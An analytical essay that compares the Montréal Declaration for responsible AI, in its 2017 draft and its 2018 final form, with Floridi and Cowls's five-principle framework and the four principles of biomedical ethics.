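# The Montréal Declaration in Floridi and Cowls's five-principle framework for AI

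## The 2017 Montréal draft and the four principles of bioethics

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a statement of ethical principles from the Université de Montréal. The university announced a draft with seven principles on 3 November 2017 and launched the final text, with ten, on 4 December 2018. In 2018 and 2019 the philosopher Luciano Floridi, his co-author Josh Cowls and AI4People, a European forum on the ethics of AI, compared the draft with five other documents and condensed all six into five principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. They use "explicability" to mean both that people can understand how an AI system works and that someone is accountable for how it works. The other four principles come from medical ethics, where the American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and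 James Childress set them out in 1979. Whether the draft's seven principles fit into this scheme depends a good deal on the draft's wording and on what Beauchamp and Childress meant their principles to do.

### The draft Declaration

The draft came out of the Forum on the Socially Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, which the Université de Montréal and Québec's public research funds held at Montréal's Palais des congrès on 2 and 3 November 2017. Travers (2017), in *Montreal Forum Tackles Ethics in AI*, put attendance at about 400, from AI, academia and government. Ville de Montréal's events page, *Forum AI responsible* (2017), listed topics ranging from cybersecurity and legal responsibility to health care and smart cities. Participants also asked who is to blame when a machine makes a bad choice from data that people gave it. Another theme was bias, which Travers illustrated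 with the risk scores that American courts use in decisions on bond and sentencing. Journalists at ProPublica had found that the scores marked Black people as likely reoffenders at almost twice the rate of white people.

Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal who specialises in democracy and social justice, started the project and chaired its scientific committee, according to his OECD profile, *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*. The project team's mid-term report, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable (2018), lists eight others who drafted the text with him. Two were computer scientists, Joëlle Pineau of McGill University and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Vincent Gautrais came from law, Pascale Lehoux from public health and Guillaume Chicoisne from the research institute IVADO. Martin Gibert, Christine Tappolet and Peter Railton work in philosophy and ethics, and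 their background probably explains some of the draft's vocabulary.

The drafters kept the text short because the first list was meant only to start a public consultation, as the team explained in the mid-term report. They chose simple wording that few people would dispute and left the public to interpret and complete it. The consultation opened in February 2018. Dilhac later explained to Canada's Parliament, in testimony available on openparliament.ca, why the work should not be left to experts. He argued that AI affects everyone, so everyone should have a chance to speak about it. Experts can clarify a moral dilemma, he said, but they cannot settle it alone in a multicultural society, and people will not trust AI unless they have had a part in the conversation. He added that companies should stop trying to write the principles in place of citizens and experts. Bengio (2018), in *The Montréal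 Declaration*, described the longer-term aim as a set of principles on which governments could base new rules and laws.

The seven sentences of the draft were an initial proposal, and a reader who takes them for Montréal's settled view in a later comparison reads more into them than the drafters intended.

The draft's short preamble states that intelligence, natural or artificial, has no value in itself and is a tool that can bring people closer to the things they value or take them further away. Seven values follow, each with one proposed principle. The table uses the English wording that Travers published a few days after the forum.

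| Value | Proposed principle for the development of AI |
|---|---|
| Well-being | It should "ultimately promote the well-being of all sentient creatures." |
| Autonomy | It should support every human being's autonomy, and keep that of computer systems under control "in a responsible way." |
| Justice | It should promote justice and try to end all discrimination, including by gender, age, ability, sexual orientation, origin or religion. |
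| Privacy | It should guarantee respect for privacy and let people who use AI see their personal data and "the kinds of information that any algorithm might use." |
| Knowledge | It should "promote critical thinking and protect us from propaganda and manipulation." |
| Democracy | It should promote "informed participation in public life, cooperation and democratic debate." |
| Responsibility | Those who develop AI should assume their responsibility "by working against the risks" of their innovations. |

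The well-being principle covers sentient creatures, meaning those that can feel. This includes animals, and would include a machine if one ever came to feel anything. The breadth looks deliberate, since the drafters also write in the preamble that intelligent machines interact with sentient beings "humains ou non humains." The autonomy principle, by contrast, mentions only human beings.

That principle uses "autonomy" in two senses. A person's autonomy is the power to run their own life, while a computer system's is the ability to act without its designers, which the drafters describe in the preamble as new in history. They want to increase human autonomy and control that of computer systems, but they do not state who should control the systems or how much independence is too much.

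The draft's privacy principle covers both the protection of privacy and access to information. People who use AI should be able to access their own data and the types of information an algorithm draws on. This is a modest form of transparency, which readers might not expect to find under privacy. People would learn what goes into a system, but not how the system weighs it or why it reached a given result. The right is also limited to people who use AI, and a defendant whose bond a judge sets with the help of a risk score may not count as a user. No other principle in the draft calls for AI systems to be understandable.

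The draft's principle of responsibility obliges developers to work against risks, but leaves open the question from the forum about who should answer for a mistake after it has happened. English readers could easily have thought the principle covered that question, because the French word *responsabilité* was translated inconsistently. Travers gives it as "responsibility", but the organisers of a discussion group on the draft listed the seventh value as "accountability" in their announcement on Meetup's *AI Ethics*.

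The values can conflict, which raises questions such as whether a state should watch its citizens more closely to keep them safe, or whether a smart device should push people towards healthier habits if that reduces their autonomy. Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable acknowledges these conflicts but rejects a ranking of values fixed in advance and does not expect single, final solutions. Medical ethicists had reached much the same position decades before.

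### The four principles of biomedical ethics

Doctors have always had duties to their patients, but few people tried to state them as general principles until the 1970s. Beauchamp, in *Principles of Health Care Ethics*, describes the older outlook as maximising medical benefit and minimising harm, with little attention to truthfulness, privacy, justice or the vulnerability of research subjects. Scandals helped to change this outlook, and Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, cites the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, as one of the abuses behind the Belmont Report of 1978. In that report, a US national commission named respect for persons, beneficence and justice as three principles for research on human subjects.

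Beauchamp and Childress had begun work on their own list in 1975, and published its four principles in 1979 in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. They wanted medicine to be less preoccupied with doing good, to show more respect for patients' own decisions, and to take social justice into account.

**Respect for autonomy** concerns people's capacity to decide for themselves. It includes a negative obligation not to subject a person's decisions to controlling constraints, and a positive obligation for doctors to disclose information, make sure the patient has understood it and help the patient reach a decision. A surgeon must respect an informed patient's refusal of an operation. A doctor who manipulates a patient by withholding relevant facts violates the principle, even without using force.

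**Non-maleficence** is the duty not to cause harm, whether on purpose or through negligence. In one of Beauchamp's examples, physicians classified political dissidents as mentally ill and then treated them with harmful drugs.

**Beneficence** requires people to prevent harm, provide benefits and balance those benefits against risks and costs. Treating the sick is the obvious example, but Beauchamp also includes a doctor helping a patient find financial assistance.

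The commission behind the Belmont Report had treated "do no harm" as part of beneficence. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, Beauchamp and Childress separated the two because people distinguish them in ordinary moral talk and treat the duty not to injure as stricter. That duty can still be outweighed. In his later chapter, Beauchamp gives the example of blood donation, where saving a life clearly justifies the small harm the needle does to the donor.

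**Justice** is about distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly. Beauchamp and Childress offer no single rule for this. They start from the formal idea that like cases should be treated alike, but admit that this settles little until someone decides which similarities matter. They draw on egalitarian, libertarian and utilitarian theories to decide this. One of their medical examples is research that repeatedly recruits its subjects from the same groups, although everyone in society stands to benefit from the results.

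### When the principles conflict

Suppose a Jehovah's Witness, whose faith forbids blood transfusion, bleeds heavily on the operating table. Beneficence favours giving her blood, since she may die without it, but respect for autonomy favours honouring her refusal. *Ethics in the operating room*, a review of the literature on surgery, found that every paper it covered on this problem framed it as a conflict between these two principles.

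American patients have a legal right to refuse blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* reports a consensus that a doctor who withholds a treatment the patient has validly refused does no moral wrong. It is often hard to tell whether a refusal is valid, because patients do not always state their wishes clearly, and a surgeon may have to judge how well anyone knows what the patient wants. Surgeons can also make operating without a transfusion less dangerous by using other fluids and preparing carefully.

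If the patient is instead a child and the parents refuse on the child's behalf, the refusal is much harder to defend as respect for the patient's autonomy, because it no longer comes from the person whose life is at stake. The principles are the same, but a reasonable doctor may come to the opposite decision.

Philosophers call such principles *prima facie*. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* gives the usual definition, that such a principle is binding unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation. Applying these principles involves specification and balancing. Specification turns a general principle into a narrower policy for a type of situation. For example, a hospital might specify respect for autonomy as a rule that staff honour a competent adult's written refusal of blood. Balancing is reasoning about which norm should prevail in a particular case. *Compassionate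 Principlism* quotes an example from Beauchamp and Childress, in which a physician has promised to take her son to the library but has a patient in need at the end of her shift. She asks how urgent the library trip is, whether they could go later and whether a colleague could take over. If the patient is likely to die without her, her obligation to the patient outweighs the promise.

Beauchamp writes that neither rules nor practical judgements follow from the principles by straightforward deduction, and he calls the framework "abstract and spare" until someone adapts it to particular circumstances. According to Mittelstadt, much of that adaptation in hospitals happens through ethics committees, professional codes and licensing bodies, and doctors seldom invoke the high-level principles directly. *The four principles* provides some experimental support for the idea that the principles alone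 decide little. It reports that when people judged four medical scenarios, including the case of the Jehovah's Witness child, the weight they gave each principle in the abstract did not predict their judgements.

Scholars still disagree about whether the list of four principles is complete. Raanan Gillon, who edited the first edition of *Principles of Health Care Ethics*, wrote in his foreword to the second that in more than twenty-five years he had found no plausible fifth principle that some combination of the four could not cover. But the new editors dropped the four principles as the book's common thread and doubted that extracting common principles was easy or helpful at that stage. A short list is easy to teach and remember, but people may overlook values that are not on it. The same worry applies to Floridi and Cowls's framework, which reduces six documents on AI to five principles.

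### Lists of AI principles in early 2018

By the spring of 2018 there was plenty of material to condense. The Montréal team surveyed the field in *Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had produced 23 principles after a three-day conference at Asilomar in 2017, and more than 1,200 researchers had signed them. At the end of 2017 the engineers' association IEEE released the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, the work of several hundred engineers and AI researchers. France's data protection authority published the results of a public debate that December. Reports followed in March and April 2018 from the French government's Villani mission, a committee of the House of Lords in Britain, and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission.

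The Montréal team saw some agreement among these efforts and had opened a dialogue with the European group. It also wrote of "inflation éthique" (ethical inflation) and repeated the European group's warning about "ethics shopping," in which the ethical burdens of AI could shift to the parts of the world with the least demanding standards if there was no coordinated approach. The team also feared that talk of ethics would become so common that it turned banal.

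## How the 2018 and 2019 papers fitted Montréal into five principles

Floridi and Cowls (2019) shared the Montréal team's view that there was too much talk of AI ethics. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, they call the problem "principle proliferation" and argue that lists of AI principles are redundant if they agree and confusing if they differ. Either way, people who draft laws and technical standards lose time working through them. Floridi and Cowls think the worst result would be a "market for principles," where a company could shop for the list it found most appealing. They set out to check whether the best-known lists agreed and, if so, to build a single framework from them.

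The comparison went through three main versions, which share much of their wording. Cowls and Floridi's *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework* compared five documents in June 2018. *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, by Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, added a sixth that November. They were writing for AI4People, which the European institute Atomium-EISMD had launched that February. Floridi chaired its scientific committee and Cowls was rapporteur. The committee wanted a basis for 20 policy recommendations and saw no point in drafting another list of principles. The third version, published in 2019, leaves out the recommendations and concentrates on the comparison.

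In a footnote in all three versions, the authors explain that they used the Montréal principles as they stood on 1 May 2018, when the Declaration was a seven-principle draft. The November article appeared eight days before the final Declaration. In the summer of 2019, about seven months after the final text came out, the footnote still described the Declaration as open for comments.

### Six documents and 47 principles

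Five of the six documents were the Asilomar principles, the Montréal draft, the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, the European Group on Ethics (EGE) statement and the House of Lords committee report. The sixth, added late, was the list of tenets from the Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, academics and civil society groups.

Floridi and Cowls give three criteria for choosing documents. Each had to be no more than three years old. It had to deal with AI's effects on society as a whole, which ruled out guidelines for a single industry. It also had to come from a reputable organisation that involved several kinds of stakeholders and had at least national scope.

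The Montréal draft easily meets the first two criteria. It fits the third less clearly, because a university and Québec's provincial research funds organised the forum behind the draft, although the participants were international. The authors do not discuss this. They published the criteria only in 2019, a year after picking five of the six documents, so the criteria may describe the chosen documents without being the main reason they were chosen.

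Floridi and Cowls count 47 principles in the six documents. They do not print a breakdown, but we can work one out. Asilomar has 23 principles, of which they left out five on research, leaving 18. They counted only three of the Partnership's eight tenets, because the others concern the organisation's internal aims. The Montréal draft has seven principles, the House of Lords committee's code has five, and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (2018) has nine, lettered (a) to (i). That leaves five for the IEEE, and Floridi and Cowls do mention five IEEE topics: human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and misuse. The breakdown is also consistent with the June version, in which they counted 44 principles before adding the Partnership's three.

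Montréal supplies about 15% of the 47 principles the authors kept, and Asilomar 38%. They had good reasons for leaving out ten of the original 57, but their later claim to have captured every principle applies only to those 47.

### The four principles from medicine

Beneficence was the easiest principle to find. The papers quote Montréal's sentence on the well-being of "all sentient creatures" next to one from the IEEE on human well-being, and sum up the principle as promoting the well-being of people and the planet. Montréal's principle loses some of its scope in that summary, because animals have no clear place in it. The reference to the planet comes from the EGE's principle of sustainability, which concerns the conditions for life on Earth and a good environment for future generations.

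For non-maleficence, Floridi and colleagues quote the Montréal draft's responsibility principle, which asks developers to work against the risks of their innovations, alongside Asilomar's warning about an AI arms race and the IEEE's about misuse. They want to prevent both deliberate harm (misuse) and accidental harm (overuse). They find it unclear whether these warnings are about the people who develop AI or the technology itself, "Frankenstein or his monster." The Montréal sentence is one of the clearer ones because it places the duty on developers.

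Privacy also falls under non-maleficence, but the authors quote no Montréal wording for it. They report only that five of the six documents include privacy as a principle. The November article adds that the IEEE covers it under human rights, so the IEEE must be the exception and Montréal one of the five. The article also says that the documents tie privacy closely to people's access to their personal data and control over its use. This matches the Montréal draft, which covers privacy and access to data in a single principle.

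Autonomy needed more adjustment. Floridi and colleagues point out that patients in medicine mostly lose it involuntarily, when they are no longer mentally able to make their own decisions, but people who adopt AI hand over some of their decisions willingly. Floridi and colleagues therefore propose a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people keep the power to choose which decisions they make themselves. They can delegate a decision when there is an overriding reason, such as efficacy, but they must be able to take it back. For example, a pilot may leave the flying to the autopilot but can switch it off at any time.

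The June version used a slightly different name, "decide-or-delegate," and apparently made delegation easier to justify. Cowls and Floridi allowed it there whenever other interests, such as efficiency, outweighed the loss of control. They did not explain why they later asked for "overriding reasons."

The 2019 paper quotes less of the Montréal draft on autonomy than the 2018 versions did. Both 2018 versions quote the draft as calling on AI development to promote human autonomy "and control … the autonomy of computer systems," omitting the words "in a responsible way." The 2019 paper ends the quotation after "all human beings," dropping the clause about computer systems. It still introduces the sentence as a call for balance between human and machine decisions, although the half it quotes mentions only humans, and it still concludes that people should restrict the autonomy of machines. The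 cut was probably just to save space, since the 2019 paper also shortens the EGE's sentence on autonomy. But someone who reads only that paper will not learn that the Montréal drafters wanted to control the autonomy of machines.

Even in 2018, the Asilomar principles were a closer source for the model than the Montréal draft. They already included the idea that "humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems."

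Justice is a more straightforward match, because Montréal uses the word. The authors quote the draft's call to promote justice and eliminate discrimination. In the November article, they find three meanings of justice across the documents: correcting past wrongs such as discrimination, sharing the benefits of AI, and preventing new harms such as damage to existing social structures. Montréal's wording clearly supports the first. The authors rely mainly on Asilomar and the EGE for the second, and they take the concern about systems of mutual assistance, such as social insurance, from the EGE. Montréal's general call to promote justice could also cover the second and third meanings, but its drafters did not spell them out.

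### The argument for explicability

Floridi and Cowls think that AI needs a fifth principle, although Gillon saw no need for one in medicine. They arrive at it by asking how far the comparison with medicine holds, and whether people are like the patient receiving AI as a treatment, the doctor prescribing it, or both.

Floridi and colleagues found that the documents described the roles of people and AI inconsistently. The EGE wanted AI itself to contribute to justice, while the Montréal drafters wrote that "the development of AI" should promote it, which emphasises what people do. The House of Lords committee wrote of citizens flourishing "alongside" AI.

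The authors answer that people can be in either the doctor's or the patient's position, depending on who they are and the circumstances. A small part of humanity develops the technology, and almost everyone else lives with the results. An engineer who builds credit-scoring software is in the doctor's position at work but in the patient's when a bank uses another company's software to assess her mortgage application. She then has reason to ask how the software works and who is responsible for it. Explicability covers both questions, the first under the name of intelligibility and the second under accountability. In 2019 the authors specify that AI should be intelligible to non-experts, such as patients and customers, as well as to engineers.

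They also argue that the other four principles depend on explicability. People need to understand what AI is doing to society before they can tell whether it does good or harm. Someone who delegates a decision should know how the AI would act in their place. Justice requires that someone answer for a serious failure, and that person is hard to identify without knowing why it happened.

AI4People's recommendations include much of this. Floridi and colleagues want people to be able to get a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of socially significant decisions that AI systems make. They also propose procedures for examining algorithmic decisions in court and a way for people to seek redress, possibly through an "AI ombudsperson." The Montréal draft contains nothing so specific, so it is surprising that the authors count it among their sources for the principle.

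### Montréal's mark for explicability

Near the end of the 2019 paper, Floridi and Cowls include a table showing which of the five principles each of the six documents contains. Montréal has all five, as do Asilomar, the EGE and the House of Lords committee. The Partnership has four and the IEEE has three.

The authors quote the draft Montréal Declaration to support matching it to four of the principles, but not to explicability. They write that all six documents refer to the need to understand AI's decision-making and hold it to account, and then list the terms used. In 2019 these are "transparency" for Asilomar and the EGE, "transparency" and "accountability" for the IEEE, "intelligibility" for the House of Lords committee, and "understandable and interpretable" for the Partnership. They give no term for Montréal, either in 2019 or in the two earlier versions.

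Since the authors do not explain the mark, any account of it is an inference from the draft's wording.

The privacy principle comes closest to intelligibility because it has a clause on access to data. Under that clause, the mortgage applicant could learn, for example, that the bank's software uses her postcode, but not how much it affects the decision. Floridi and colleagues also treated access to data as part of privacy, which they placed under non-maleficence.

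The democracy principle calls for "informed participation in public life" but does not mention AI systems as something citizens should be informed about. A reader could connect it to explicability by arguing that citizens can hardly debate AI in an informed way if nobody can explain it to them, but the principle leaves most of that argument unstated.

Responsibility is the most likely basis for the link to accountability. Floridi and Cowls define accountability as the answer to who is responsible for the way AI works, and the draft's responsibility principle says that developers should assume their responsibility. They may also have seen the principle called "accountability". A discussion group on Meetup listed the seventh value, responsibility, under that name and sent its members to the same page of the Declaration's website that Floridi and Cowls cite. The group's announcement also refers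 to the Declaration project as "we", so the organisers seem to have copied the Declaration's own introduction. However, the principle covers only preventing harm, not answering for it afterwards.

The authors had also already used responsibility for non-maleficence, so using it for explicability would count it twice. The White Paper version of the November article (AI4People 2019) states that each principle in the documents falls under one of the five. If that means only one, then well-being, autonomy and justice go to the principles that match them, and privacy and responsibility both go to non-maleficence. Only knowledge and democracy remain to support the mark for explicability, and the authors mention neither, so it is more plausible that they counted some principles twice.

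The mark for explicability needs less support if a document has to cover only one half of the principle, either understanding AI or accountability. The 2018 paper seems to have treated one half as enough, since the only term it gave for the EGE was "accountability." That was a fair description of the EGE's sixth principle, "Rule of law and accountability," under which governments should clarify who is liable for damage. The 2019 paper changed the EGE's term to "transparency" without explanation, so every document named in its list has at least one term about understanding AI. By that standard the Montréal draft looks weak, because it includes only a limited right to see what information goes into a system.

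Removing the mark would weaken the framework only slightly, since 26 of the table's 30 cells would still be filled and five documents would still support explicability. The mark matters more for Montréal, because it suggests that the draft called for explicable AI, when its drafters had asked for some access to data and some responsibility from developers.

### The claim to capture all 47

Floridi and Cowls conclude that the five principles "capture every one of the 47 principles" in the six documents. The table cannot establish this, because it only shows whether each document contains something on each of the five, such as beneficence. A document could have all five marks and still include a principle that fits none of them. Testing the claim would require a list that shows where each of the 47 principles fits in the framework.

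None of the three versions maps Montréal's principles to the five item by item. In June 2018, Cowls and Floridi referred readers to a forthcoming paper, *The Utility of a Principled Approach to AI Ethics*, for a fuller account of their method, and the November article repeats the reference. The 2019 paper drops it, perhaps because the 2019 paper, which adds the selection criteria and the table, took the forthcoming paper's place.

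A reader can reconstruct most of the mapping of the seven Montréal principles onto the five from the quotations. The last column below is partly inferred, and its entries for knowledge and democracy are entirely inferred.

| Draft principle | Treatment in the papers | Likely place in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Quoted | Beneficence |
| Autonomy | Quoted, but shortened in 2019 | Autonomy |
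| Justice | Quoted | Justice |
| Privacy | Counted, not quoted | Non-maleficence |
| Responsibility | Quoted | Non-maleficence, perhaps also explicability |
| Knowledge | Not mentioned | Autonomy and non-maleficence |
| Democracy | Not mentioned | Autonomy, with some difficulty |

Montréal's knowledge principle fits easily under autonomy. Its clause on propaganda and manipulation belongs there because manipulating people violates their autonomy, as when a doctor manipulates a patient. Floridi and colleagues also count unintentional nudging in undesirable directions among the harms to prevent, so deliberate propaganda is surely one of those harms too. The other part of the principle, critical thinking, also points to autonomy because it helps people make up their own minds.

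Montréal's democracy principle is harder to fit into the five. Democracy has its own principle in two of the six documents Floridi and Cowls used, Montréal's and that of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), but they discuss neither. The EGE treats self-determination through democracy as a central part of human dignity and autonomy, and Floridi and Cowls could have extended their autonomy principle to include it. As they describe it, though, autonomy is about dividing decisions between people and machines, whereas the Montréal drafters were asking for cooperation and debate among citizens. People could keep full control over what they delegate to AI and still take little part in public life.

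## The final Declaration of December 2018 and what it changed

The Université de Montréal launched the final Declaration on 4 December 2018, eight days after the AI4People article appeared, so Floridi and colleagues could hardly have used it. Floridi and Cowls had time to use it in their 2019 paper, whose table includes newer documents such as the European Commission expert group's April 2019 guidelines and the OECD's 2019 recommendation. But they kept the old Montréal draft and the footnote calling it open for comments. By then people were signing the final text, as the AI institute Mila had invited all citizens to do on launch day in *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Floridi and Cowls probably carried the footnote over from the earlier versions without checking it again.

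The seven sentences of the draft had meanwhile grown into ten principles with 62 sub-principles.

### The consultation

Most of the public discussion took place in the first half of 2018. Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* reports 15 workshops over three months with more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders. Participants, in groups of five to eight with a facilitator, discussed scenarios set in 2025 about education, health, smart cities, justice or work, then proposed recommendations. In one scenario, Soline, an elderly woman with dementia, lives at home with a robot that prepares her pills and talks to her, and her family can check every interaction. Participants asked whether her relatives and medical staff would still be responsible for her, and whether she wanted her family to know everything.

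Dilhac described a longer process when he testified to the Canadian parliament's Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics in May 2019. According to the official record, *Témoignages* (2019), he spoke of more than 20 public events over eight months, mainly in Québec but also in Paris and Brussels, and of an online consultation. He was probably counting events besides the 15 workshops.

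Both the 2018 article and the 2019 paper call their six sources "expert-driven." That is fair to the Montréal draft, since a group of experts suggested its seven values. It is less fair to the final Declaration. Experts wrote that too, but the 18 people credited, nearly all academics, drew on the consultation. Some sub-principles resemble points from the workshops. For example, one group worried that a pupil would have to live with a data profile throughout school, and the final text warns against locking people into a user profile, especially in education. But the Declaration does not identify which ideas came from the public, so it is hard to tell how much the citizens changed.

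### The ten principles and the rules for reading them

The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Montréal Declaration Responsible AI, 2018) begins with instructions for reading its principles. The principles are not ranked, but circumstances can give one more weight than another. Readers must interpret them consistently, and each principle's scope generally limits that of the others.

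Dilhac told the committee, as an example, that privacy may count for less in medicine, but only if the use of the data helps to improve patients' health and each person consents. The first condition comes from the well-being principle and the second from autonomy. This is close to the balancing that Beauchamp and Childress recommend, though the drafters do not explain how to find the limits when the principles give less guidance.

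The table lists all ten principles of the final Declaration. Neither paper by Floridi and his co-authors sorts them into the five-principle framework, so the last column is this report's own attempt to do so by applying the definitions in those papers to the Declaration's wording.

| Final principle | Main requirement | Trial place in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Well-being | AI must allow the well-being of all sentient beings to grow | Beneficence, partly non-maleficence |
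| 2. Respect for autonomy | AI must respect people's autonomy and increase their control over their lives | Autonomy |
| 3. Protection of privacy and intimacy | AI and data collection must not intrude on private life | Non-maleficence and autonomy |
| 4. Solidarity | AI must be compatible with bonds among people and generations | Justice and beneficence |
| 5. Democratic participation | People must be able to understand, debate and control AI | Explicability, partly autonomy |
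| 6. Equity | AI must contribute to a just and equitable society | Justice |
| 7. Diversity inclusion | AI must not reduce social and cultural diversity or people's choice of lifestyle | Justice and autonomy |
| 8. Prudence | Developers must anticipate harmful consequences and try to avoid them | Non-maleficence |
| 9. Responsibility | AI must not lessen human responsibility for decisions | Explicability and autonomy |
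| 10. Sustainable development | AI must be environmentally sustainable | Beneficence |

All ten principles in the final Declaration can be placed within the framework, but only four fit reasonably well under a single heading. This comparison tests how well the framework fits a document that Floridi and Cowls had not used. It does not refute their claim to capture 47 principles, because the final ten were not among them.

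Some of the changes make the Declaration easier to fit into the five-principle framework. Knowledge is no longer a separate principle, and its concerns about critical thinking and propaganda now fall under autonomy, where they already seemed to belong. The new principle of sustainable development matches the framework's concern for the planet.

The final Declaration still extends well-being to all sentient beings. *Portrait 2018 des recommandations internationales en éthique de l'IA* (Gibert, Mondin and Chicoisne 2018), a survey for the Montréal project, called this one of the Declaration's most original elements. None of the seven documents it examined mentioned animal well-being. Floridi and Cowls's summary of beneficence as the well-being of "people and the planet" therefore leaves out the other sentient beings that the Montréal team deliberately kept.

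Under sub-principle 1.4, on well-being, AI must not become a source of "ill-being" unless it makes possible a greater well-being that people could not otherwise attain. This combines two of the five principles, beneficence and non-maleficence, which Beauchamp and Childress kept separate. The Montréal drafters seem to allow harm whenever the gain is large enough, and they do not specify whether the people harmed must also be the ones who benefit.

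The drafters called the Declaration an open document, to be revised as technology and knowledge changed, but the project's website still had the same ten principles in July 2026. The web version, *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, differs slightly from the 2018 document. It prints one autonomy sub-principle twice and omits another, which forbids public institutions from using AI to promote or discredit a particular idea of the good life. It also repeats one paragraph of the preamble in place of another, so these differences are probably copying errors.

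### Explicability and democratic control

The final Declaration provides ample support for the explicability mark given to the draft, which itself had little to support it. Its principle of democratic participation requires AI systems to meet criteria of "intelligibility, justifiability, and accessibility."

The Declaration defines a system as intelligible if a person with the necessary knowledge can understand its mathematical model and the processes that determine it. Sub-principle 5.1 requires systems whose decisions affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation to be intelligible, but only to their creators. Under 5.2, those decisions should also be justifiable to the people who use the system or are affected by it, which means giving them reasons, including the most important factors, in language they understand. If her postcode was one of those factors, a mortgage applicant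 could learn how it affected the bank's decision, whereas under the draft she could learn only that the software used it.

Accessibility includes access to code. Public authorities and relevant stakeholders must be able to inspect the code of any algorithm, public or private (5.3). The code of algorithms that public authorities use to make decisions must be open to everyone, unless misuse would carry a high risk of serious danger (5.5).

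Gibert and colleagues, two of whom had helped to write the draft Declaration, had observed that its privacy principle did not mention transparency. They also noted that its democracy principle did not address who should control the development of AI, and wondered whether governance and transparency belonged there. The final Declaration puts both under its democratic participation principle.

Floridi and Cowls value explicability mainly as a support for the other four principles. The Montréal drafters also want citizens to have a say in what public systems are for. A welfare agency that uses software to choose which claimants to investigate could satisfy the principle of explicability by explaining each choice and naming an official who answers for mistakes. Under 5.6 of the Declaration, citizens should also have the opportunity and the skills to deliberate on the software's objectives and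 the limits of its use.

In AI4People, Floridi and colleagues recommended participatory methods for deciding which tasks people should not delegate to AI, and structured public consultation on AI policy. These are recommendations for carrying out the principles, whereas the Montréal Declaration makes democratic control a principle itself. The five-principle framework can cover most of Montréal's principle 5 under explicability, but it loses the political purpose of democratic control unless someone adds it back under autonomy.

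People can also expect too much of transparency. Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan, who testified alongside Dilhac, preferred a method used to detect housing discrimination. Two testers ask a landlord for an apartment at about the same time and compare the answers, without needing to know what the landlord was thinking. Dilhac agreed that people overestimate transparency and thought such tests were probably the best way to find problems, although he also wanted authorities to examine how systems reach decisions. If they are right, people can discover some harms without understanding how a system works, and Floridi and Cowls's argument that the other principles depend on explicability is stronger for accountability than for intelligibility.

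### Solidarity

Floridi and Cowls call the EGE "unique among the documents" in defending solidarity. This was true of the versions they compared, but Montréal had a separate principle on solidarity by the time their paper appeared in 2019. Dilhac made the opposite mistake when he told the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that the solidarity principle "is not found in other documents." The EGE had included solidarity in the title of a principle in March 2018, together with justice and equity. The Montréal team knew the EGE's statement, so Dilhac may have meant that no other document had a principle solely about solidarity.

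The two documents also use the word "solidarity" differently. Point 4.6 of the Montréal Declaration, which favours sharing individual and collective risks more fairly, comes close to the EGE's concern for mutual assistance. AI4People likewise recommended a "solidarity mechanism" for severe risks from AI. But most of Montréal's solidarity principle is about personal relationships. AI should reduce isolation and should not replace people in work that depends on good human relationships.

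Justice adequately covers the sharing of risks, but it covers Soline's case less well. The health service could give every patient like her an equally good robot for free, and she might still be lonely because her family had stopped visiting. Beneficence would count her loneliness as a loss of well-being, so the framework can cover solidarity if the reader divides it between justice and beneficence.

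Sub-principle 4.5, which discourages cruelty towards robots that look or behave like people or animals, is harder to place in the five-principle framework. A robot that feels nothing cannot suffer, so the objection must be to what such cruelty does to the people involved or to their relationships. The sub-principle could go under beneficence, which includes dignity, but the papers contain nothing very similar.

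### Privacy

Floridi and colleagues treat a breach of privacy as a harm and put privacy under non-maleficence. This classification fits Montréal's rules on confidentiality and rule 3.8, which forbids using AI to imitate someone's voice or appearance in order to damage their reputation or manipulate others.

Other parts are about people's right to decide. Under 3.4, AI must not build profiles of people's preferences to influence them without their free and informed consent. Under 3.6, people must have extensive control over their personal data, and companies must not make them give it up in return for a service. People should also be free to donate their data to research (3.7). A shop that secretly used profiles to steer customers towards better purchases would violate 3.4 even if it did them no other harm.

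Even if the secret profiling is itself the harm, as Floridi and colleagues could answer, autonomy better explains why consent would make the profiling acceptable. The older medical form of autonomy, which emphasizes disclosure and consent, fits best here. The "decide-to-delegate" model is about which decisions people hand to machines, and customers who share their data may not be delegating any decision.

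Dilhac doubted that agreeing to a company's terms protects people enough. He told the committee that users do not have time to read Facebook's contract, which allowed the company to collect information about them from other applications. He said the law should regulate such contracts.

### Responsibility and blame

Under the draft, developers were expected to work against risks. In the final Declaration, that duty falls mainly under the prudence principle, while the responsibility principle covers who makes decisions and who is accountable for the results. Only human beings can be responsible for decisions that follow from an AI system's recommendations (9.1), and only they may decide to kill (9.3).

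Sub-principle 9.2 is stricter than Floridi and Cowls's autonomy principle. It requires a person to make a free and informed final decision whenever the decision affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation and there is time. Floridi and Cowls would let people delegate such a decision for the sake of efficacy. A bank whose software assessed mortgages better than its staff might therefore have a good reason to let it decide alone, but 9.2 would still require an employee to make the decision.

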